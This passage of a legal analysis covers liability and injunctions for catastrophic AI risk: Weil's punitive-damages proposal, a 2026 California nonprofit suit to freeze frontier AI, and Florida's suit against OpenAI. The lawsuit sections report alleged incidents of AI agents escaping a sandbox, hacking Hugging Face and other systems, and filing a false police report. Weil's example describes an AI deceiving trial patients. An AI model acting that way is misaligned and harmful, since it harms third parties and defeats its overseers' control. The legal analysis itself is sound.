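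The rule against penalties limits the sum such a clause can set. A sum of $1 billion would match the expected harm to the world, but a judge would compare it with the hospital's own likely loss and might well refuse to enforce it.

### Why the figures are so far apart

| Measure | Total on the invented numbers | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Price premium | $120 million | Subscribers, $12 each |
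| Cost of supplying the filter | $50 million | Subscribers, $5 each |
| Disgorgement of the cost saved | $50 million | Subscribers, if a court allows it |
| Expected harm | $1 billion | Everyone, 12.5 cents each |
| Monitoring | The price of the program | People with significant exposure |
| Sum fixed by contract | Whatever the contract says | The customer who negotiated it |

In many ordinary sales, these figures would be closer together. An airbag protects the driver who buys it, so what she will pay reflects the danger to her. A subscriber who cared only about herself would pay at most 12.5 cents for the filter, because that is her share of the expected harm. Ten million such subscribers would together pay at most $1.25 million, too little for any company to build a $50 million filter.

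The 5 percent premium therefore depends on subscribers being willing to pay 96 times their own share of the danger. They might do so out of concern for other people, or because they think a careful company makes a more reliable product. But a developer's lawyer would likely question that assumption in front of a jury.

Subscribers make up about one-eighth of 1 percent of the people at risk. The rest of the world bears nearly all of the danger but bought nothing from the developer, so they have no premium to recover and no contractual right to the filter. An award for expected harm would cover them, but courts seldom grant one before the harm occurs. A civil penalty like those in California's SB 53 avoids the valuation problem because the legislature decides what a breach can cost, but the money goes to the state.

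### Gabriel Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has suggested a way to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He would therefore "pull forward" the cost of those risks into cases about smaller accidents by adding punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation.

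His *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and several become ill and sue. The accident shows that the system would harm people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same fault might have done something much worse. If releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would make the developer pay a millionth of the monetary value of that loss, spread across the cases that such accidents produce. Richard Posner used a figure of $600 trillion for human extinction in his collider calculation, which would make the total $600 million.

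Weil calculates each plaintiff's punitive award as N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA):

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's type of injury is connected to the larger danger, and EA is the average for all the compensable injuries. If a precaution that halves the plaintiff's expected injury also halves the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If it cuts the catastrophic risk by only a tenth, EP is 0.2.

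Suppose someone uses the unfiltered model to make a poison and injures a woman, who wins $2 million in compensation. N is the $1 billion from the invented example, and the total compensable harm the developer should have expected is $20 million. Her injury is a tenth of that total, so if its connection to the larger danger is average, she receives another $100 million. If the precautions that would have protected her were only a quarter as effective as average at preventing an epidemic, she receives another $25 million instead. The last part of the formula is meant to keep companies from preventing only the small accidents that get them sued while ignoring the large ones.

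The formula works properly only if CT is the harm expected in advance. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance of a single $20 million accident and no chance of any other, so the expected harm was $2 million. If the accident happens, the formula multiplies $1 billion by 20 and divides by 2, giving an award of $10 billion. A one-in-ten chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer $1 billion on average, as Weil intends. But he also writes that estimating CT means working out how much harm the system has actually done. That would replace the $2 million with $20 million, reducing the award to $1 billion and the developer's expected cost before the release to $100 million.

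### Objections to the proposal

Weil accepts that courts would have to change the law considerably. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and his *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* says there is no precedent for basing them on a risk that never materialized. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. A safety pledge might help a plaintiff prove recklessness, because a company that ignores its own published threshold will find it hard to claim it was unaware of the danger.

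The Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the woman's $100 million in punitive damages is fifty times her compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Weil's awards are based almost entirely on danger to such people. A statute that set the formula in advance would at least give developers fair notice, which is one of the Court's concerns.

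Estimating N is also difficult. Weil would rely on tests of whether a model can cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it is to do so if it can. He concedes there may be no single correct answer but thinks juries, with help from experts, could choose a reasonable one. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) recounts a more general doubt from Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, who thinks it is premature to rely on existing tort law while the norms around AI are still developing.

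Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators take over. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the core policy problem directly. Ramakrishnan, one of Weil's critics, has since raised the more worrying objection in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers they are often best placed to discover. He therefore considers liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

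That objection is particularly serious for Weil's plan, which relies on safety tests to estimate N. Weil partly anticipates it by basing N on what the developer knew or reasonably should have known, so a company could not escape by refusing to test. But a jury would then have to guess the results of tests nobody ran.

Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that his approach fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to follow smaller accidents. An engineered epidemic may be one. Someone who wants to start an epidemic has good reason to avoid attention beforehand, and the first injury could be the start of the disaster.

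A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) addresses who should pay after a disaster. If one developer could not pay for all the harm it had caused, its competitors would have to cover the rest, with riskier firms paying more. That would give victims more money and companies a reason to worry about each other's safety. But even an entire industry's resources may be too small to cover the harm. Congress has long capped liability for nuclear accidents according to the insurance available to the industry, but as Kierans and colleagues observe, the cap does not limit the damage an accident can do.

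Weil's proposal for punitive damages also requires someone to be injured first. In the hypothetical case nobody is hurt, so no plaintiff wins compensation and a court has nothing to add punitive damages to. The prospect of a large award might make the developer more careful before the release, but once it decides to take the risk, the proposal gives nobody grounds to sue until an accident happens.

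Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models, a position he was still presenting in a February 2026 talk listed by Harvard College (2026). An insurer could charge more for a model without a filter or refuse to cover it, so the developer could lose money before anyone was hurt. But the insurer would take the catastrophic risk into account only if it were liable for the punitive awards, which California does not currently allow insurers to pay.

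## Advocacy groups sue five AI companies in a California state court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court. They did not ask for money, only for a court order stopping all five companies from building more powerful AI systems. Plaintiffs who cannot prove a loss worth suing over can seek a court order alone.

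The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. One of their lawyers, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the groups want an injunction that would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

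No judge had ruled and no defendant had responded in court by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they formally receive a complaint, so the first answers are due in mid-December at the earliest.

### Dangerous development, not a broken promise

Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

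- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly make themselves more capable
- trying to build artificial general intelligence, which would match or beat humans at most mental tasks, or a still more powerful superintelligence
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that could slip out of its developers' control

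None of these is a breach of a safety pledge. The groups would object just as much if every company had fully followed its safety framework.

They do rely heavily on the companies' own words, but mostly on warnings and not on promises. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also quote a document that Anthropic filed two days before the lawsuit, ahead of its stock-market listing. It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That is better evidence than a remark in an interview, because a company can get into serious trouble for misleading investors. (On the other hand, lawyers tend to fill these filings with every risk they can think of.)

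Suing over AI development in general avoids some of the problems with suing over pledges. A company can rewrite its framework or word it so loosely that nobody can prove a breach. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026 that asks for outside safety checks but sets no sanction or mandatory timeline, and a breach is hard to prove without a deadline. But without a promise to enforce, the judge has to decide how much danger is too much, as Hunt's judge would have had to do.

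The groups have much better facts than Hunt, who listed harms that could happen. They allege that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a protected environment and hacked a platform belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. The commentator Pascal Hetzscholdt notes in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026) that OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. The complaint also describes an agent that got into an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

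These incidents fit poorly with the order the groups want. The systems responsible already existed on November 12, so the injunction would leave them in use. It would also forbid a future model that was more capable but easier to control. The groups argue that developers who cannot control today's systems will do worse with stronger ones, which is plausible but still a prediction. The incidents would better support a narrower order, such as one keeping experimental agents off the internet until the companies could contain them.

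### Why the groups used the Unfair Competition Law

A federal court would probably have treated these groups much as it treated Hunt. But Article III does not bind California's courts, and the state's Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue before a business practice has begun. The law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" practice and allows an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in one.

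Hetzscholdt reports that the groups allege both unlawful and unfair practices. A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law. California's appeals courts disagree about how to test for unfairness when the plaintiff is not a competitor. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require the plaintiff to show that the practice offends an established public policy. Under the first approach, the judge would have to weigh the benefits of more advanced AI against the risk of a catastrophe.

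Until 2004, the law was even more generous to plaintiffs and let anyone sue on behalf of the general public without having lost anything. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a Californian accused Nike of lying about working conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes, but did not claim that the statements had harmed him. The California Supreme Court let the case proceed, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million. Under that version of the law, someone like Hunt could probably have sued in California over a false statement in a safety framework.

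But some lawyers had abused the law by suing small businesses, such as auto repair shops, over trivial violations and demanding settlements. In November 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the practice. The attorney general and some local prosecutors can still sue without showing any loss.

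### Can a group's own spending count as a loss?

The advocacy groups base their claim of injury on resources they say they had to divert from planned work to address the harms threatened by each company's models, according to Ali Swenson's Associated Press report, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Fear of extinction is not a loss of money or property, and the hacked computers belonged to other people. Hugging Face could point to whatever it spent on dealing with the attack, but it is not a plaintiff.

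The groups' best authority for this argument is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The insurer Aetna had a policy that discouraged doctors in its network from referring patients outside it. The association, which represents California physicians, thought the policy was illegal, and its staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating it and helping doctors respond. The lower courts held that the association had no standing, but the California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that an organization loses something of economic value when it has to divert paid staff time to a new problem.

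The court required the organization to have had a genuine mission before the dispute and to have spent the resources responding to a practice that threatened that mission. Money spent on the lawsuit, or on preparing for it, does not count. The court held only that the association had enough evidence of a loss for the case to continue, and did not decide whether Aetna's policy was illegal.

Public Citizen seems to meet these conditions most easily. Its website, which carries the announcement *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), also covers drug prices, campaign finance and climate change, so its staff take time from other work when they deal with escaped AI agents. The Alliance for Secure AI may have the weakest claim to a loss, even though it is the group most devoted to the problem. It exists to warn people about advanced AI, so the companies can argue that it would have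 spent the money anyway.

The groups must also have suffered a loss caused by each defendant. If Public Citizen spent a month on OpenAI's escaped agents, that does not show it lost anything because of Meta. The allegation about "each" company may be enough at first, but the groups will later need evidence, such as staff records showing who worked on which company's conduct and what they would otherwise have done.

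A less obvious threat to the groups' standing is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. The California court had drawn on federal cases that let organizations sue over diverted resources, and a year later *Alliance* read those cases narrowly. The medical associations had spent money on studies and petitions about the abortion drug, but the Court said that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". In Proposition 64, voters declared that they wanted to stop suits in which no client had an injury under the federal Constitution's standing rules. The companies can therefore argue that courts should now narrow California's rule to match the federal one. The groups can answer that voters adopted the federal test as it stood in 2004, and that California's highest court has the final say on what state statutes mean. A trial judge in San Francisco will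 probably follow *Aetna* and leave this argument for an appeal.

### An injunction but no damages

A private plaintiff who wins under the Unfair Competition Law can get an injunction and the restitution of money or property that the defendant took, but not damages. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a broker said it had lost a $30 million commission because a rival bidder won a South Korean radar contract with bribes and sexual favors. The California Supreme Court held that the broker could not use this law to claim the rival's profits, because the money had never belonged to the broker.

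The advocacy groups spent their money on their own work and did not pay it to the AI companies, so they have no restitution to claim. They can still seek an injunction, since California courts do not require a plaintiff to qualify for restitution first. But without restitution, a developer that loses the case would keep everything it has already earned.

The same statute also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but only public prosecutors can collect them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief* against the carmakers Hyundai and Kia relies on this statute.

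### Borrowing other laws, including SB 53

Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law. California courts say the statute "borrows" the violation, and a plaintiff can often sue over it even if only officials can enforce the other law directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a group sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors. The California Supreme Court let the case go ahead, although the criminal law it relied on gave private groups no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the same court allowed claims based on a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed customers' right to sue under it.

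A plaintiff might try to borrow SB 53 in the same way and ask a judge to order a developer to follow its own safety framework. But SB 53 lets only the Attorney General sue for its civil penalties.

SB 53 reserves its penalties for the Attorney General, but that probably does not rule out a private injunction, because a plaintiff seeking one would not be asking for penalties. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that another law blocks an unfair-competition claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. California's 2018 consumer privacy act contains a broader ban, stating that nobody may use it as the basis for a private suit under any other law. SB 53 has no equally explicit sentence.

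A developer would answer that legislators deliberately chose a single enforcer so that one office would interpret the rules consistently. It could add that California courts do not let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to get around a complete ban on private suits, and that they have applied this rule to some claims against insurers. No appeals court appears to have decided the question for SB 53.

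The advocacy groups do not list a breach of SB 53 among their five practices, but a paying subscriber might make better use of one. In the hypothetical release without a filter, she could claim the price premium as her lost money, cite the SB 53 breach as the violation, and ask for an order that keeps the model offline until the filter works. She would have to prove that the breach caused her loss, but a loss of a few dollars would be enough because the Unfair Competition Law sets no minimum. Some developers' terms send customers' disputes to private arbitrators, but the California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a company cannot make customers entirely give up the right to seek an injunction for the public's benefit. Such a suit may be the most direct way for a private person to halt a model over a broken pledge, though nobody seems to have tried it.

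Hacking is the easiest of the groups' listed practices to connect to an existing law. California makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer system without permission. The companies would say they did not know what their agents were doing, and the groups would have to show that this is no excuse. No statute forbids artificial general intelligence or self-improving AI, so the groups need a broader legal theory for those.

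### Public nuisance

That theory is public nuisance. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and point to both past incidents and future harm. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that is "injurious to health" or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The groups' allegations follow this definition closely. Swenson reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

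Plaintiffs have sued makers of dangerous products for public nuisance before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it could poison children. But local governments brought that case. A private person can sue over a public nuisance "if it is specially injurious to himself, but not otherwise". Courts generally require that the harm differ in kind, not just in degree, from the harm to the public. If a builder illegally blocks a road, every driver loses time, but only a driver who crashes into the barrier has a special injury.

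This rule makes it harder to sue over a shared danger. In *Koll-Irvine v. County of Orange* (1994), the owners of business property beside an airport complained that its fuel tanks might explode. A California appeals court held that they had shown no special injury. The owners were at least closer to the tanks than most people, whereas human extinction would harm everyone in the same way.

The groups may be trying to avoid the rule. The title of their complaint mentions only violations of the Unfair Competition Law, so they appear to be borrowing nuisance law instead of suing under it. They can therefore argue that they need to show only a loss of money or property. The companies will probably reply that "but not otherwise" is the type of explicit bar that judges must respect under *Cel-Tech*. The companies' argument seems stronger, because those words restrict the lawsuit itself and not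 just one remedy. If the groups lose on this point, they could still argue that diverting staff is a special injury, since most Californians have no staff to divert.

The advocacy groups must also show that the companies cause the nuisance. In the *Firearm Cases* (2005), a California appeals court rejected nuisance and unfair-competition claims against gun companies because the plaintiffs had not linked the companies' sales practices to criminals' getting guns. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a terrorist who misuses its model. That defense is less convincing when the developer's own agent hacks a website without being told to, because there is no criminal to blame.

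### If the companies move the case to federal court

The companies would presumably prefer to be in federal court, where a judge would apply Article III, but they may not be able to move the case there. A defendant can sometimes move a state-law case to federal court when the parties come from different states, but generally not if any defendant that has been served is from the state where the plaintiff sued. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California.

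The companies could instead argue that the case depends on federal law. Oil companies made this argument after Oakland and San Francisco sued them over climate change, but the Ninth Circuit held in *City of Oakland v. BP* (2020) that the cities' nuisance claim did not arise under federal law. A federal defense, such as an argument that national AI policy overrides state law, is not normally enough to move a case to federal court either.

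Moving the case to federal court would also put the companies in the uncomfortable position of arguing that the groups have Article III standing, because whoever moves a case there has to show that the court has jurisdiction. If the groups lack standing, the case would normally go back to the state court.

In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), customers sued a parking company in state court for printing their credit cards' expiration dates on receipts. The company moved the case to federal court and then asked the judge to dismiss it because the customers had suffered no injury. The Seventh Circuit ordered the case returned to state court. The standing rules that defeated Hunt would therefore probably only delay these groups.

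### What the companies are likely to argue

None of the companies has publicly set out a defense. Claims Journal reports that Meta declined to comment and the others did not immediately respond. The closest thing to an answer came from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who called for policies that apply "to the entire AI industry – not just one company" after Florida asked a judge for a similar order in September. Suing five companies partly meets this objection, but developers in China and elsewhere could carry on. That should not affect standing in a California court, although a judge might ask how much good the order would do.

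The companies will probably also argue that the decision belongs to legislators. California judges can refuse relief under the Unfair Competition Law if granting it would require them to decide complex economic policy or do a regulator's work. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), nursing home residents asked a judge to enforce a legal minimum of 3.2 hours of nursing per patient per day. An appeals court left the matter to the state's health department. Whether anyone may build a more capable AI is a far bigger question than whether nursing homes provide the required hours. The groups can reply that the residents in *Alvarado* had a regulator to turn to, whereas no American agency has to approve an AI model before its release.

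In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The groups are asking a judge for a stricter rule than the one Newsom rejected, since theirs would apply to a more capable model however safe it was. Their best reply to the veto is that, under *Cel-Tech*, the state does not permit something merely by failing to prohibit it.

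The vague wording of the proposed order is another weakness, because a judge has to be able to tell when a company has disobeyed it. It is unclear whether a new model is "more capable" if it writes better code than its predecessor but gives worse medical advice, or whether a company's best system on November 12 includes one that it had built but not released. The part about research is similarly unclear because someone would have to decide when an AI agent stops assisting engineers and starts directing the work.

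Before the groups sued, lawyers had urged caution about such suits in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. Hetzscholdt thinks that the groups have credible evidence of AI systems getting around safety controls but that their claims about human extinction remain speculative. He also objects that they treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. People use many medicines and aircraft whose behavior nobody can predict with certainty. The criticism is fair, but regulators check medicines and aircraft before the public uses them.

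Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, describes a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. A company that privately wanted to pause might therefore benefit from losing to the advocacy groups, because obeying a judge's order is much easier to defend than making a deal with competitors.

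## Florida asks a judge to stop OpenAI from building new models

A state attorney general can sue without having lost money or diverted staff. On September 28, 2026, about six weeks before the advocacy groups sued in San Francisco, Florida's attorney general asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safeguards.

The attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI on June 1 in Highlands County, in rural central Florida. The defendants are five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Four of the ten claims are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others cover negligence, defective products, fraud and public nuisance.

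The September motion requests a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT, restrict the collection of young children's data, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product's safety, and require it to make the chatbot less human-like. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the safeguards for new models as "third-party guardrails", so OpenAI's own safety team presumably could not provide them.

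Altman had publicly supported slowing AI development, and Florida tried to use this against him. Its lawyers wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus asked his sailors to do before they passed the Sirens. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered in a statement that safe development starts with what companies do themselves, and that policies should cover the whole industry. That reply is fair, because someone can support a rule for every company without agreeing to be the only one bound by it. Still, Altman's support for a slowdown will make it harder for OpenAI to tell the judge that one would harm the public.

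By then the case had already gone to federal court and returned to state court. OpenAI had moved it to federal court because Florida cited a federal children's privacy law, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) explains. Florida replied that it was suing only under its own laws and had cited the federal law to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair. In September the federal court held that it had no jurisdiction and sent the case back, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

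No hearing or ruling on the motion has surfaced as of early December 2026. The motion is the latest event listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). The delay is unsurprising because Florida did not ask for an emergency order. Under the Florida Rules of Civil Procedure's *1.610 Injunctions* (2026), a judge can issue a temporary injunction without notifying the other side only if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before that side could respond.

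### Past harms and future dangers

Florida alleges that ChatGPT has already helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and made children dependent on it. The state still has to prove these claims, but they concern past harm, so the judge would not have to predict anything. The request to stop OpenAI from building new models does require a prediction, because those models don't exist yet and haven't hurt anyone.

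| What Florida wants | The harm it mainly relies on | Has that harm allegedly happened in Florida? |
|---|---|---|
| Minors kept off ChatGPT | Self-harm, violence and dependence | Yes |
| Parental consent before collecting data from children under 13 | Loss of privacy | Yes |
| No misleading claims about safety and accuracy | Users trusting unreliable advice | Yes |
| A less human-like chatbot | Emotional dependence | Yes |
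| No new models without independent safeguards | AI agents that escape control | Mostly not yet |

To support the last request, Florida cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions. These include the Hugging Face and Australian incidents that the advocacy groups also describe, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and attempted hacks of US government websites. These incidents mostly affected people outside Florida. Florida also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz note that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

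The June complaint contains two allegations about broken safety pledges. The Florida Attorney General says OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power but gave it only 1 or 2 percent, much of it on the company's oldest and worst chips. He also says OpenAI tested its 2024 model GPT-4o for one week, when months were necessary, so that it could launch a day before Google's competing model. Employees were reportedly "dismayed" that the company had treated its new Preparedness Framework as an afterthought.

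Florida uses both allegations to support its argument that OpenAI deceived the public about how carefully it tests its products, and neither is a separate claim. Much of the evidence comes from newspaper and magazine articles, so the state will need documents or sworn testimony to prove the allegations.

### The ordinary test for a preliminary injunction

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the usual federal test in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). The Navy was training sailors to find submarines with sonar off southern California, and environmental groups said that the noise injured whales and dolphins. The lower courts had restricted the training while the case continued. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show four things:

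1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favors the plaintiff.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had allowed an injunction based on a "possibility" of irreparable harm, and the Supreme Court said that was too lenient. It lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged. The Court reasoned that the public's interest in a well-trained Navy mattered more, even if the sonar was harming whales. An AI developer could make a similar argument if the government wanted its newest model for national defense.

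Florida's courts normally require much the same. In *Storer Communications, Inc. v. State, Dept. of Legal Affairs*, a 1991 case about the marketing of a cable channel, the court said a plaintiff must establish irreparable harm and a clear legal right, among other things.

### Applying the test to the missing filter

Suppose a subscriber in the hypothetical case asks a federal judge to take the model offline until the promised filter works.

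She has a good chance of winning if the pledge was part of her contract, because nobody disputes that the filter is missing. A worried resident with no contract would have trouble at this first step, however dangerous the model is.

Irreparable harm is harder for the subscriber to show. Her clearest injury is that she overpaid, and a refund would repair that. An epidemic would be irreparable, but *Winter* requires her to show that it is likely, and the added chance in the earlier example, 1 in 10,000, is too low.

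She could rely on Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Winter*. Ginsburg wrote that judges have sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win, and that she did not think the majority had ended that practice. That reasoning would suit a case in which the developer's own records prove the breach. But a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm is so low that even a sympathetic judge might hesitate.

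To assess the balance of hardships, suppose the filter will take three months to finish. Keeping the model offline until then would cost the developer up to $600 million in subscription revenue. If the $1 billion of expected harm in the earlier example builds up evenly over a year, three months without the filter would account for $250 million of it, so the developer seems to have more at stake. But if two-thirds of subscribers would keep paying for the older model, the developer would lose only $200 million, which is less than the expected harm.

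The subscriber's own share of that $250 million is about 3 cents, since the danger is spread over 8 billion people. A judge who compared only the two parties' hardships would rule for the developer. The judge would have to consider the danger to everyone else as part of the public interest, along with the people who use the model at work and the possibility that a competitor would soon release something equally dangerous. The pledge helps the subscriber here, because it shows that the developer once thought the filter was worth waiting for.

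### The order that kept one account locked

The California judge who kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked in April 2026 had a much easier decision. If the woman was right about her ex-boyfriend, the harm was likely and imminent, and money could not have repaired it. The order also did not affect any other user.

A plaintiff worried about an epidemic cannot name the person who will start it. But if a developer learned that a particular user was asking its unfiltered model about pathogens, a judge could order that user blocked for much the same reasons. The order would be useful, but it would protect people only from users the developer had already noticed.

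### Why Florida has less to prove

Florida avoids most of this test because it is suing under a statute that lets officials seek injunctions for the public. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal held in *Millennium Communications & Fulfillment, Inc. v. Office of Atty. Gen* (2000) that the state does not have to establish irreparable harm, the lack of another remedy, or the public interest. The legislature has in effect already decided that the public benefits when a court stops an unfair or deceptive practice.

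The state must still show a "clear legal right" to the injunction, as the Florida District Court of Appeal (2015) confirmed in a later case. In practice, it must be substantially likely to win. To win a deception claim, it has to show that the practice would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. It doesn't have to show that anyone bought something or was harmed because of the practice.

In the hypothetical case, Florida could therefore sue on the day the model went on sale. But its case, like the subscriber's, would be much stronger if the developer had advertised the filter.

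The Florida Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Motion for Temporary Injunction* (2020) against Traffic Jam Events, a marketing company, is a typical request of this kind. During the first weeks of the pandemic, the company had mailed Floridians advertisements for a used-car sale that looked like government stimulus checks for $3,344.68. The state pointed out that the company would lose nothing legitimate by stopping. It also argued that its request met the rest of the ordinary test for an injunction, in case the judge wanted that assurance. OpenAI can argue that it has far more to lose, and a judge may want to consider that even if Florida law does not require it.

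A federal court probably would not have applied the lighter burden. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), federal labor officials wanted Starbucks to rehire workers it had fired during a union campaign. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the officials had to meet the ordinary four-part test, because Congress had not clearly replaced it. That decision interprets a federal statute and does not bind Florida's courts when they apply a Florida one. OpenAI therefore lost the likely benefit of the four-part test when the case went back to Highlands County.

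Florida also has an advantage over private plaintiffs because a Florida judge can excuse the state from posting a bond. Jimerson Birr's *The Four Things You Must Prove to Win an Injunction in Florida* (2026) explains that a plaintiff must normally post one to cover the other side's losses in case the injunction turns out to be wrong. The hypothetical subscriber might have to find security for up to $600 million.

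If Florida wins the whole case, it can also collect a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. If a court counted each of a million Florida users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 billion, though a judge would be unlikely to award anything close to that.

The lighter burden applies to the consumer-protection claims, not to negligence or common-law nuisance. The injunction also has to match the violation, so if OpenAI deceived people about its safety testing, the natural remedy is an order to stop deceiving them.

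To stop development, Florida would do better to argue that releasing a poorly controlled model is unfair. Florida's definition of an unfair practice covers conduct that is "substantially injurious to consumers". Its courts also give great weight to federal consumer law, which includes practices likely to cause substantial injury. The Florida statute allows an injunction against anyone "likely to violate" it, so the state does not have to wait for the release. But training a model before anyone can buy it may not count as trade or commerce with consumers.

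### Nuisances that have not happened yet

In its nuisance claim, Florida asks the court to "halt the threat of future harm". Under the doctrine of anticipatory nuisance, judges have long been able to stop a nuisance before it begins, but they have usually demanded strong evidence.

An English case, *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), shows why. A paper manufacturer needed clean water from the River Irwell, and a chemical company upstream was piling up waste that would eventually leak a poisonous liquid. The judge refused to stop the company because the leak might be years away, and by then scientists might have found a way to make the liquid harmless. AI developers often make a similar argument about safety research. It is reasonable if the company can still remove the waste when the research fails, but less so if a developer has already published a model's weights.

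The Illinois Supreme Court was more willing to act in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company had buried toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine, and experts warned that the ground could sink and release it. The company had government permits and said its site was safe, but the court ordered it to close the site and dig up the waste. The court reasoned that it did not have to wait for a foreseeable disaster to happen.

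One of the judges, Howard Ryan, agreed with the result but suggested a different test. He thought the worse the possible harm is, the less probable it should have to be for a court to grant an injunction. That test would help someone who fears an engineered epidemic far more than the *Winter* test does. But it has no clear limit, since a bad enough disaster would justify an injunction at almost any probability. Ryan's opinion was a concurrence, so it does not bind other courts, even in Illinois.

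During the 104-day Wilsonville trial, the judge could study a specific site and the chemicals in it. Florida wants an order before any trial, and the order would cover models OpenAI has not yet designed.

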